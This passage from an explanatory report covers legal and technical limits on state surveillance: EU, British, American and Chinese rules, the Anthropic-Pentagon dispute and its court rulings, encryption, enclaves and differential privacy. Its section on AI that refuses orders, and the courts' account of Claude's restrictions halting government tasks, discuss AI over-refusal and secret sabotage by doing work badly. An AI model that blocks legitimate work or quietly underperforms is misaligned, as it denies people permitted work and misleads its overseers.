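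The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion extends to the bans. An intelligence agency could therefore run live face recognition on a crowd without breaking the Act, though the Act would apply if the police used the same system to look for burglars. The restrictions on police also do not bind Denmark, which has opted out of the part of EU law they rest on.

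Intelligence agencies must still obey the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows surveillance for national security only if it is lawful and necessary. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in the case of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police had used face recognition to identify him and probably to find him. But Russia had left the convention by then, and even in countries that comply, a ruling can come years after the arrest.

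### Britain

Britain has no statute specifically about police face recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) says that residents of Croydon, in south London, would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's policies to understand the legal basis for police use of face recognition on their high street.

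Courts have set some limits. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over where to use facial recognition cameras and whom to look for. London's Metropolitan Police later adopted a more detailed policy, which campaigners also challenged. One of them, Shaun Thompson, was walking near London Bridge when the software matched him to a picture of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

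The police won *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), in which the High Court held that their policy gives officers clear enough rules. The policy limits the cameras to crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security operations such as those at major events, and places where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not decide whether the arrests justify scanning millions of faces.

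The government plans a law that would allow live face recognition only where officers believe wanted people could be present, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In a city of nine million people, that could be true of almost any busy street, so the rule's final wording will be important. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that breaks the rules. William Webster, whose office oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how officials would measure proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of 17 November, the government had not introduced the bill in Parliament.

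Although the debate is about vans that scan faces live, British police also routinely search recorded images. They run over 25,000 face searches a month on the national police database, comparing pictures from crime scenes with photographs of people they have arrested. The public is more comfortable with these searches than with live ones. In a Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, 1 per cent said searches of recorded images were never acceptable, compared with 8 per cent for live searches for crime suspects.

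The planned law will not cover covert surveillance. Privacy International complains that when British governments regulate AI, they exempt the intelligence agencies from many of the rules. But the agencies face a stricter rule than the police on large datasets. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, they generally need a warrant to keep and examine a large dataset that is mostly about people of no intelligence interest. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge must approve it, though a 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy. PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* (2026) argues that a stored collection of CCTV images almost certainly counts as such a dataset, and that the police should have to follow the same rules.

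### American states and cities

San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019. Boston passed a similar ban the next year, as did Portland, Oregon, which also barred private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Some states have set narrower limits. Washington generally requires a warrant for live or continuous tracking, while Maine lets police run face recognition searches only in serious cases and with probable cause.

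These local bans have been easy to evade. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules did not allow this.

Illinois has one of the strongest laws on companies' collection of face scans. Since 2008, companies have needed people's consent, and anyone whose rights they violate can sue. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. The law does not apply to state and local government.

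State rules on number plate readers show the advantage of deleting data. California has long barred its police from sharing plate records with federal agencies or other states, but some forces shared them anyway, and in 2025 the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for refusing to stop. New Hampshire requires police to delete records within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for, so officers there have almost nothing to share. But detectives who learn of a murder the next morning can't look up which cars passed the house.

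In 2025, Montana became the first US state to restrict government purchases of personal data. Its law bars state and local agencies from buying information, including phone locations, instead of seeking a court's permission to obtain it. The law does not bind federal agencies.

### China and the Council of Europe

China's rules on face recognition took effect in June 2025. Companies may not make it the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and nobody may install it in hotel rooms, public toilets or changing rooms. An organisation that stores face data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities. The rules give people useful protection against a landlord or gym that demands a face scan.

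China's privacy and face recognition rules restrain the police much less than they restrain companies. The privacy law lets state bodies process personal data without consent when they need it for their legal duties, and the police ministry helped write the face recognition rules. Another regulation, in force since April 2025, requires operators of public security cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days. The state can therefore protect people from intrusive companies while keeping its own access to the data, and that protection may even make the state's access more acceptable.

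The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. The treaty requires AI to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but bans no particular use. Governments must consider whether they need bans, but they can choose how to apply the treaty's principles to companies and don't have to apply it to national security.

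### Four cases under each set of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to four kinds of surveillance. "Privacy law" means general data protection law, which requires a legal basis for using personal data and usually limits how public bodies can reuse it.

| | Live face search in a crowd | Later search of stored video | Language model reads lawfully held messages | Purchase of location data |
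|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU police | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed for specific crimes; new approval rule from December 2027 | Privacy law; no prediction of crime from profiling alone | Privacy law |
| British police | Allowed under force policies | Allowed, without a specific statute | Privacy law | Privacy law |
| British intelligence agencies | Rules on covert surveillance | Warrant to keep a bulk dataset | Limits on selecting messages of people in Britain | Warrant to keep a bulk dataset |
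| US states and cities | Banned in some cities; warrant in Washington state | Banned in some cities; limited in some states | Very few rules | Restricted in Montana |
| China | Allowed for public security | Allowed; footage kept at least 30 days | Little restraint on police | Police can demand the data |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | General principles | General principles | General principles | General principles |

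The rules are most detailed for live face recognition and least detailed for language models, although using a model to read every text message in a country would cost far less than using one to watch every camera. One likely reason is that people can see a camera van, and someone like Thompson knows when it has misidentified him. People whose messages a model has read rarely find out, so they have nothing to take to court or to a newspaper.

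Lawmakers could narrow the gap by extending the ban on biometric categorisation to all kinds of data, so that the police could not use AI to sort people by political opinion, whether from their faces or their forum posts. The extended ban would have to apply only to the state, or it would also stop political parties from using AI to choose which voters to canvass. It would also need an exception for investigating violent extremism, which a government could stretch to cover its ordinary opponents.

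### Objections from police and industry

Police chiefs argue that strict bans let dangerous people go free. Neil Basu, a former head of British counter-terrorism policing, compares live face recognition to fingerprints and DNA, and stresses that an officer makes the final decision. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests that London's police attributed to the technology in a year concerned violence against women and girls. The EU's ban makes exceptions for a list of crimes that includes rape but not stalking. A ban like this would therefore have a real drawback, which its supporters should admit.

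The comparison with fingerprints is less convincing, because the police do not take fingerprints from everyone who walks down a street. The officer's final decision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Officers stopped Thompson after a false match and kept questioning him. Lawmakers could meet part of the police's objection by adding stalking and other serious offences to the list while still requiring outside approval.

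The police also say that existing safeguards are enough. After the High Court ruling, London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, said the force's use of live facial recognition was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. But a force that writes its own policy can also loosen it. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that face recognition spread through police forces and businesses without any law specifically governing its use.

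Companies mostly complain about uncertainty and cost. TechUK, which represents British technology firms, says its members support clear and consistent regulation of face recognition. Clear rules also help companies sell the technology, because police forces are more willing to buy equipment they know they are allowed to use. Industry is therefore a useful ally for people seeking standards on testing and accuracy, but is unlikely to support bans.

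### Rules at work

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. It gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss them.

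The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, collecting data while they are not working, or predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. The last ban would stop a platform from scoring its workers the way Whole Foods scored its shops. It goes further than the AI Act because it does not depend on biometric data.

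Countries had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four met the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), and unions warn that some of the others plan to weaken existing labour laws. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Directives bind governments, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. Ordinary employees must rely on privacy law, national labour law and the AI Act, whose main duties for workplace systems have been postponed to December 2027.

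American states have moved cautiously. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, but the governor vetoed it as too broad. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal, though this does not help workers much if their only alternative is to find another job.

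### Export controls

A ban on using a technology at home does not necessarily stop companies from selling it abroad. The AI Act forbids police in the EU to use live face recognition in most cases, but it does not prohibit European companies from exporting the technology.

Export controls are meant to deal with such sales. Since 2021, EU rules have let governments require a licence for unlisted surveillance products that a buyer might use for internal repression or serious human rights violations. But the rules cover only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which may exclude a face recognition camera in plain view on a street. They also came too late for some sales. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that a French company, now part of IDEMIA, had supplied face recognition to the Shanghai police in 2015.

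In 2019 the United States restricted exports to the Xinjiang police and to Chinese firms including Hikvision, SenseTime and iFlyTek, citing the repression of Uyghurs. The restrictions made American components harder to get, but the companies continued to sell surveillance equipment. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that American technology companies had played a large part in building China's surveillance systems, in some cases long before the restrictions.

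Export controls work best when a few cooperating countries make something that others cannot easily copy. That is no longer true of face recognition, since Chinese companies made more of the known export deals than American companies did. It is even less true of open-weight language models, which a police force can download without going through an exporter.

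## Limits set by AI companies

AI companies can also set their own limits on how customers use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal work. The dispute tests whether a company can limit what a state does with AI.

### Terms, contracts and training

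Terms of use are the rules a developer sets for all its customers. They work only if the developer notices when someone breaks them. The developer can often detect violations when the model runs on computers it monitors, which is how OpenAI caught users drafting plans for Chinese surveillance tools.

The companies' terms vary a good deal. In late 2025, OpenAI's terms barred social scoring, profiling people to infer sensitive traits, and live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. They also required the company's approval for any national security use. Anthropic's barred finding content for a government to censor and tracking people's location or communications without their consent. Google's barred tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Taken literally, a consent rule would forbid even a court-approved wiretap. But governments can negotiate their own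 terms, so the public ones are a poor guide to what an intelligence agency may do.

Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon were looser than its public terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. But Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The government version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything.

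A developer can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, and this works even on computers the developer cannot see. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of general principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. General principles can cover cases nobody foresaw, but they make refusals harder to predict. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem.

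### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the Biden administration had accepted the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. In July 2025 the Trump administration signed a new agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, that had much the same limits.

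That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, exchanged draft wording for months. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

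Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one.

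In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
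|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic pose such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation, federal ban and contractor boycott unlawful | The second designation stands |

The difference between the laws helps explain why the courts disagreed about the risk, but not about the government's motive. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had worked within the limits for two years and raised no supply chain concerns until the dispute became public. In its four-page justification, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

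According to the extract from the ruling in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority in the Washington case pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed. This explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but less well why Trump's ban, which was not part of the Washington case, covered agencies such as the housing finance regulator.

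The courts also differed over whether Anthropic could endanger a military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Washington majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. That is possible, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. It said the difference was that it did not trust Anthropic.

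Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free speech question. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested it had other threats in mind.

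On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

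A final victory for Anthropic might not give companies a constitutional right to set such limits. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Judge Lin protected what the company said about its limits but did not decide whether the limits themselves count as protected speech.

### Who decides what is lawful?

The government's main argument is that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. The Washington majority agreed that balancing the risks is the job of the president and the defence secretary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of technology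 the military depends on.

Even some of Anthropic's defenders find this persuasive. Patel writes in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet if Musk decided Congress had not authorised a war. Michael claimed in a court statement that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other say over operations.

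This is a good reason for the military to buy from someone else, but not a reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Patel, Ball and Lin all accept that the military may buy elsewhere, and Amodei had even offered to help the Pentagon switch.

The government also argued that Anthropic's surveillance clause was unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon does not count its warrantless bulk purchases of Americans' phone location data as mass surveillance. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) told the Washington court that existing law does not adequately protect people when agencies apply AI to such data.

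Ball considers "all lawful use" a strange phrase for a contract, since missile contracts do not normally contain it. The phrase lets the administration decide what is lawful until a court rules otherwise, and courts rarely hear about secret programmes. Patel gives the example of the NSA, which once collected nearly every American's phone records under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation.

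On this point Anthropic's supporters have the stronger argument. If the law already banned everything the clause did, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting it. The clause might still have caused problems, because a company and a general could disagree in the middle of an operation about what "mass surveillance" means. A precise definition would have reduced that risk. For example, the contract could have barred the use of Claude to search purchased data on Americans who were not named in any investigation.

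### What OpenAI's contract covers

The first published wording of OpenAI's deal allowed all lawful purposes. It barred unrestricted monitoring of Americans' private information, but tied that ban to existing law, so the ban added little. After criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording in early March that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. It also excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless the two sides agreed to a further change.

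As written, the ban addresses the purchases that worried Anthropic. But it covers only deliberate surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose messages the military collects while watching foreigners. It does not protect foreigners at all. Its reference to existing law also makes it debatable whether it forbids anything the law allows. The Pentagon's announcement in May mentioned only lawful use.

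OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. As Ball describes them, OpenAI would control how the military runs the model, and the model could check whether a request amounted to domestic mass surveillance and refuse it. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. He runs a rival company and wrote the memo on the day it lost the Pentagon's business, before OpenAI announced the stronger wording. Still, nobody outside the government can check how often the model refuses requests or whether it correctly identifies surveillance.

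### Can company limits last?

An AI company has leverage over a government only while the government needs its models. When the dispute began, Claude was the only language model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Ball. The deals in May gave the military several others, so it can now take a task that Anthropic refuses to a competitor. Even so, the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, while the government was defending its measures in court. This suggests that governments find it hard to give up the best tool, even during a dispute with its maker.

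Open-weight models weaken this leverage further. Patel predicted that by 2028 they would match the surveillance abilities of the leading models of early 2027, which would let a government ignore companies' objections. This may happen sooner. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. The Pentagon is unlikely to want that model on a classified network because it is Chinese, but the best American open-weight model was only about six months behind. Simpler tasks, such as describing camera footage, do not require a leading model. A company's refusal might therefore delay the most demanding kinds of surveillance by months, and might not delay the simplest kinds.

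Secrecy makes it hard to know whether a customer is keeping its promises. Anthropic had no way to tell whether the Pentagon was obeying the company's limits. A contract could let an independent inspector with security clearance examine a sample of requests, but the government would have to agree, and the inspector would need some power to act on what they found.

Governments can also put pressure on a company without going to court. Patel points out that the American government grants permits for the power stations that data centres need, enforces competition law, and has contracts with the firms that provide Anthropic's chips and funding. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company might have given in, and others may quietly avoid such a dispute. A company can also abandon its own limits, as Google did in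 February 2025 when it dropped a promise not to build surveillance technology that violates international norms.

Company limits still have some value. Anthropic's refusal and the lawsuits that followed made the Pentagon publicly defend its view of what surveillance is lawful, and Patel thinks the refusal helped establish a norm against mass surveillance. But only a law could bind every supplier and any agency that runs an open-weight model itself.

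### AI that refuses orders

Analysts and soldiers provide some protection against unlawful orders because they might disobey them. If AI systems replace these people, the systems could restore some of that protection by refusing such orders themselves. Patel argues that AI systems need a robust sense of morality for this reason. He cites as a precedent Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and disobeyed his orders to report an attack.

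A model often has too little information to tell whether a surveillance request is legitimate. A request to summarise 200 messages looks much the same whether a judge has approved the investigation or an official is looking for critics. An agency could split a surveillance programme into small tasks, with one copy of a model describing pictures and another matching number plates. It could also falsely claim to have a warrant. A model that refused whenever it was unsure would block a lot of legitimate police work.

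Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. If 1,000 officers each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing an order, and decided independently, the chance that none refused would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of a model all responded alike, and there was a 1 per cent chance that their training would make them refuse, the chance that none refused would be 99 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the difference is smaller in practice. But decisions now made by many people would still depend heavily on how one company trained its model.

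Critics object that a model's refusals let its developer make political judgements. Nobody elected the people who write Claude's constitution, and a different company could train its model not to help enforce immigration law, or not to help an abortion clinic. Amodei has suggested that companies offer models with different constitutions and let users choose. Patel likes this idea and thinks it would be dangerous for a government to dictate AI's values. Letting users choose might work well for ordinary customers, but a government that wanted to spy on its critics would choose the most obedient model.

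A narrower rule would hold models to the standard for American soldiers, who must disobey clearly illegal orders and may assume that other orders are lawful. Developers could train models to follow this rule, and a legislature would set the list of forbidden acts, which would leave less to developers' judgment. The model should refuse openly and explain why, so that officials could go to court or do the work themselves. Secretly doing the work badly would be much worse, and would be close to the sabotage the Pentagon said it feared.

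A rule requiring AI models to refuse clearly illegal orders might stop an order to fire on peaceful protesters or to search a home without a warrant. It would do little about the surveillance at the centre of the Anthropic dispute, because a model that followed only this rule would still analyse any data its government may lawfully buy.

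## Technical limits on surveillance

If a government cannot read encrypted messages, its AI model cannot analyse them, even if the model will analyse any data the government may lawfully hold. Encryption therefore limits surveillance without relying on officials to obey rules or on the model to refuse orders. Other technical measures make records harder to link to a person, restrict the questions analysts can ask, or make it easier to catch staff who misuse the data.

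### Encrypted messages

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's phone so that only the phones in the conversation can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has no readable copy to give the police, sell or lose to a hacker. The estimate that a model could read a whole country's texts for $99,000 a day therefore applies only to texts that can be obtained in readable form.

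Even when messages are end-to-end encrypted, the police can seize a phone, hack it or persuade the other person in the conversation to show them the messages. These methods take effort for each target, so encryption pushes governments from mass surveillance towards targeted surveillance. Backups are a bigger weakness, because if a phone copies its messages to a company's servers without end-to-end encryption, the company can read them all.

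Encryption leaves most metadata exposed, because a messaging service needs an address to deliver each message. The service can choose to keep very little of this metadata. When an American grand jury demanded a Signal user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates the user joined and last connected. But the phone network still needs a phone's approximate location.

Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, argue that encryption has hindered the police less than they often claim, since they can now use location records, contact networks, face recognition and cloud backups. This is a good answer to the police's complaint, but it should worry anyone who relies on encryption to hide a political movement, because a map of who contacts whom may be enough to find the organisers.

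### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning checks messages on the phone, before encryption or after decryption. The simplest kind compares each picture with a list of known illegal images and reports any match. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a law against child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have extended scanning to encrypted messages.

Companies in the EU may choose to scan messages for child sexual abuse material if the messages are not end-to-end encrypted, and Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The legal basis for this scanning expired on 3 April 2026. In July the EU restored it until 3 April 2028 and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, according to CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. France accepted the text but recorded its "serious concern" about the exclusion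 in a Council of the EU document.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). That agreement came into doubt on 1 December, when a leaked paper showed that Ireland, which chairs the Council of national governments, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warns this could allow client-side scanning. The talks were due to end on 8 December, but on 2 December the two sides had still not agreed on important points.

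At least nine governments want to let companies search everyone's unencrypted messages for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. The European Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, only for known images, and only with a judge's approval.

Software detects known abuse images most accurately. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, considers the matching technology effective and compatible with privacy. To find new images or grooming, software has to classify content instead of matching it, and it makes more mistakes. If people sent a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false reports daily. Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes a 2025 letter in which more than 500 scientists made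 a similar objection and said that on-device detection "inherently undermines" end-to-end encryption. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the law.

Client-side scanning can be misused even when it is accurate. A phone that can check pictures against a list of abuse images can also check them against a list of protest leaflets, and its owner can't inspect the list. Supporters can reply that the law would determine what goes on the list. That is a safeguard while the law stands, but a later government would need only to change the list, because the software would already be on everyone's phone.

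### Private conversations with AI

End-to-end encryption is harder to use with an AI assistant because the model has to read a question to answer it. One solution is to run the model on the user's own device. Apple does this for tasks such as proofreading, but its devices send longer jobs, such as summarising an email, to Apple's servers. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that the devices do not tell users when this happens or let them choose to use only the local model.

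Confidential computing protects data on a server by processing it in an enclave, a part of the hardware designed to keep out even the server's owner. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses enclaves for conversations with its AI assistant on WhatsApp. Christakis and Swire describe how it works:

1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company. The relay knows who the user is but can't read the request, while Meta receives the encrypted request without the user's identity.
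2. The chip in Meta's server sends proof of which software the enclave is running. If this doesn't match the version that Meta has published, the phone sends nothing further. This check is called attestation.
3. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only it and the enclave have. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer and deletes everything.

This is much better than a promise not to look, but it requires more trust than ordinary end-to-end encryption. Users have to trust the chipmaker, the software and the relay. One security firm found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. Another firm warned that Meta could identify users if it colluded with the relay.

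Apple's system has weaknesses too. Dittmar and colleagues found that a token meant to authorise a single request worked between two and five times, and that the design could let someone with the right data link a user's requests. They did not find that Apple had done this. Outsiders also can't check that the software matches its source code by rebuilding it.

In 2025 researchers showed that someone who fitted a small device between a server's memory and its circuit board could extract secrets from enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that this requires physical access, so servers in a well-guarded data centre are safer. Such security helps against thieves, but much less against a government that can order the guards to let it in.

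According to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025), other ways to keep a question private from the company that runs the model either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. Enclaves are therefore the practical choice for now, but they limit what the company can do to protect the public. If a user tells the assistant that he is planning a shooting, the model can refuse to help, but the company can't read the conversation and warn the police.

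### Hiding individuals in statistics

A census or a health service needs some readable data about people. Differential privacy lets an organisation publish statistics from such data while limiting what they reveal about any one person. It adds random noise, so that changing one person's data would make little difference to how likely any result was. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

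Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the privacy. If ε were zero, the results could not depend on anyone's data and would be useless.

Randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s, is a simple example. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have attended an illegal protest. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who attended says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

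If a share *p* of people attended, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 3,000 out of 10,000 people say yes, the researcher can estimate *p* as 2 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 10 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But one person's yes raises the chance that they attended only from 10 to 25 per cent.

The protection weakens each time someone answers the same question with new coin tosses. After ten answers, ε is ten times as large as after one, and the ratio can reach 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000.

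It also matters who adds the noise. In the coin-toss survey, only the person answering knows the true answer. When the US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, it added the noise itself, so the government still had the original records. Accurate statistics can also harm groups. If they show that many protesters live in one district, a government can punish the whole district without identifying anyone.

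### Disguising what people write

Differential privacy does little to protect forum posts, because people post so that others can read exactly what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues say that differential privacy assumes attackers use direct matching or statistical queries. This is slightly unfair, since its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but they are right that it was not designed for this problem.

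People can instead rewrite their posts to hide who they are. In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt reported that people who deliberately changed their writing style could make authorship software no more accurate than guessing. A language model can change someone's style in seconds, but the matching method that Lermen and colleagues built relies mainly on what people say. Changing the style would not hide details such as a former employer or a rare breed of dog.

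Robin Staab and colleagues tested a method that deals with content as well. Over several rounds, one model infers the author's traits from a text and another rewrites the parts that revealed them. This protected authors better than commercial redaction tools did and kept the text more useful. But the commercial tools are a low standard, since Rui Xin and colleagues found that one from Microsoft failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical texts.

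Lermen and colleagues warn that even text rewritten by a model contains clues to identity. But they also cite a test in which the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, so careful removal of identifying details can work. Removal is harder for someone who needs to include those details, such as a patient asking for advice about a rare disease. Anonymisation also has to withstand future models, because a stronger one may read the same post in five years.

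Websites can make linking harder by limiting how much data anyone can download and by blocking automated collection. This would hinder a stalker or a small company much more than a government that can order the website to hand over its records.

### Answering one question

Police sometimes have a legitimate question about data they have no reason to see in full. For example, they may want to know whether any of 500 wanted people is staying at a hotel. Demanding the guest list would expose every guest, and giving the hotel the names might warn a suspect.

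A technique called private set intersection avoids both problems. The police turn each name into a number, scramble it with a secret key and send the scrambled list to the hotel. The hotel scrambles the list again with its own key and returns it in the same order. It also sends its guest list, scrambled once with the hotel's key, and the police scramble that list again with theirs. The order in which the keys are applied makes no difference, so a name on both lists produces the same final number. The police learn which wanted people are at the hotel and how many guests it has, but not who the other guests are. The hotel doesn't learn whom the police want.

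This works only if the police are honest about their list. The hotel can't read the list, so it wouldn't know if the police had added every journalist in the country. If they added the whole population, they would get the complete guest list. To prevent this, a judge could sign each name, and the hotel's software could reject any name without a signature. The guests would then depend on the judge to check the names properly.

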